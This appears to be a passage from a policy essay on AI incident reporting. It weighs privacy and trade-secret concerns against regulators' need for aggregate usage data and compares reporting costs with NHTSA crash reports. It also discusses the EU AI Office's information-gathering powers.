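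Outsiders rarely have these figures. Vadlamani and colleagues note that independent researchers can usually only test a system from the outside, and that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and models.

Developers reasonably object to sharing more, since a government database of private conversations would be dangerous if someone stole it or officials misused it. But the calculation above needs only totals. Companies can already produce totals with tools like Anthropic's Clio, and a regulator could request them as the FDA does through Sentinel. Stein and colleagues also suggest combining monitoring of models' written reasoning with long-term data on AI's effects, but that is harder to do safely because the reasoning may repeat what a user said in confidence.

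Even totals can reveal trade secrets, such as which industries are adopting a product fastest. Regulators could keep each company's figures confidential and publish only combined ones, but outsiders could not then compare companies. An incident report that details how someone got around a model's safeguards would help investigators, but it would also help other attackers if it became public before the developer fixed the weakness.

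The cost of incident reporting depends on what companies have to do. NHTSA expects about 9,600 crash reports and updates a year, at two hours each. That comes to about $2.4 million in labour, or roughly $23,000 for each of the 106 companies on its list. This is a small amount for a car maker, but crashes are easy to recognise. Finding one harmful conversation among millions takes far more work than filling in the form. Companies that operate in several countries may also have to report the same incident more than once. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) describes a pending EU proposal for a single entry point for incident reports, with at least 18 months to set it up.

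The EU's AI Office can already demand some information on request, rather than collecting it continuously. The Omnibus lets it order companies to give it access to systems they build on their own general-purpose models, inspect their premises and require them to keep records. The office can use these powers to investigate whether a company is following the Act, but it first has to know that there may be a problem.
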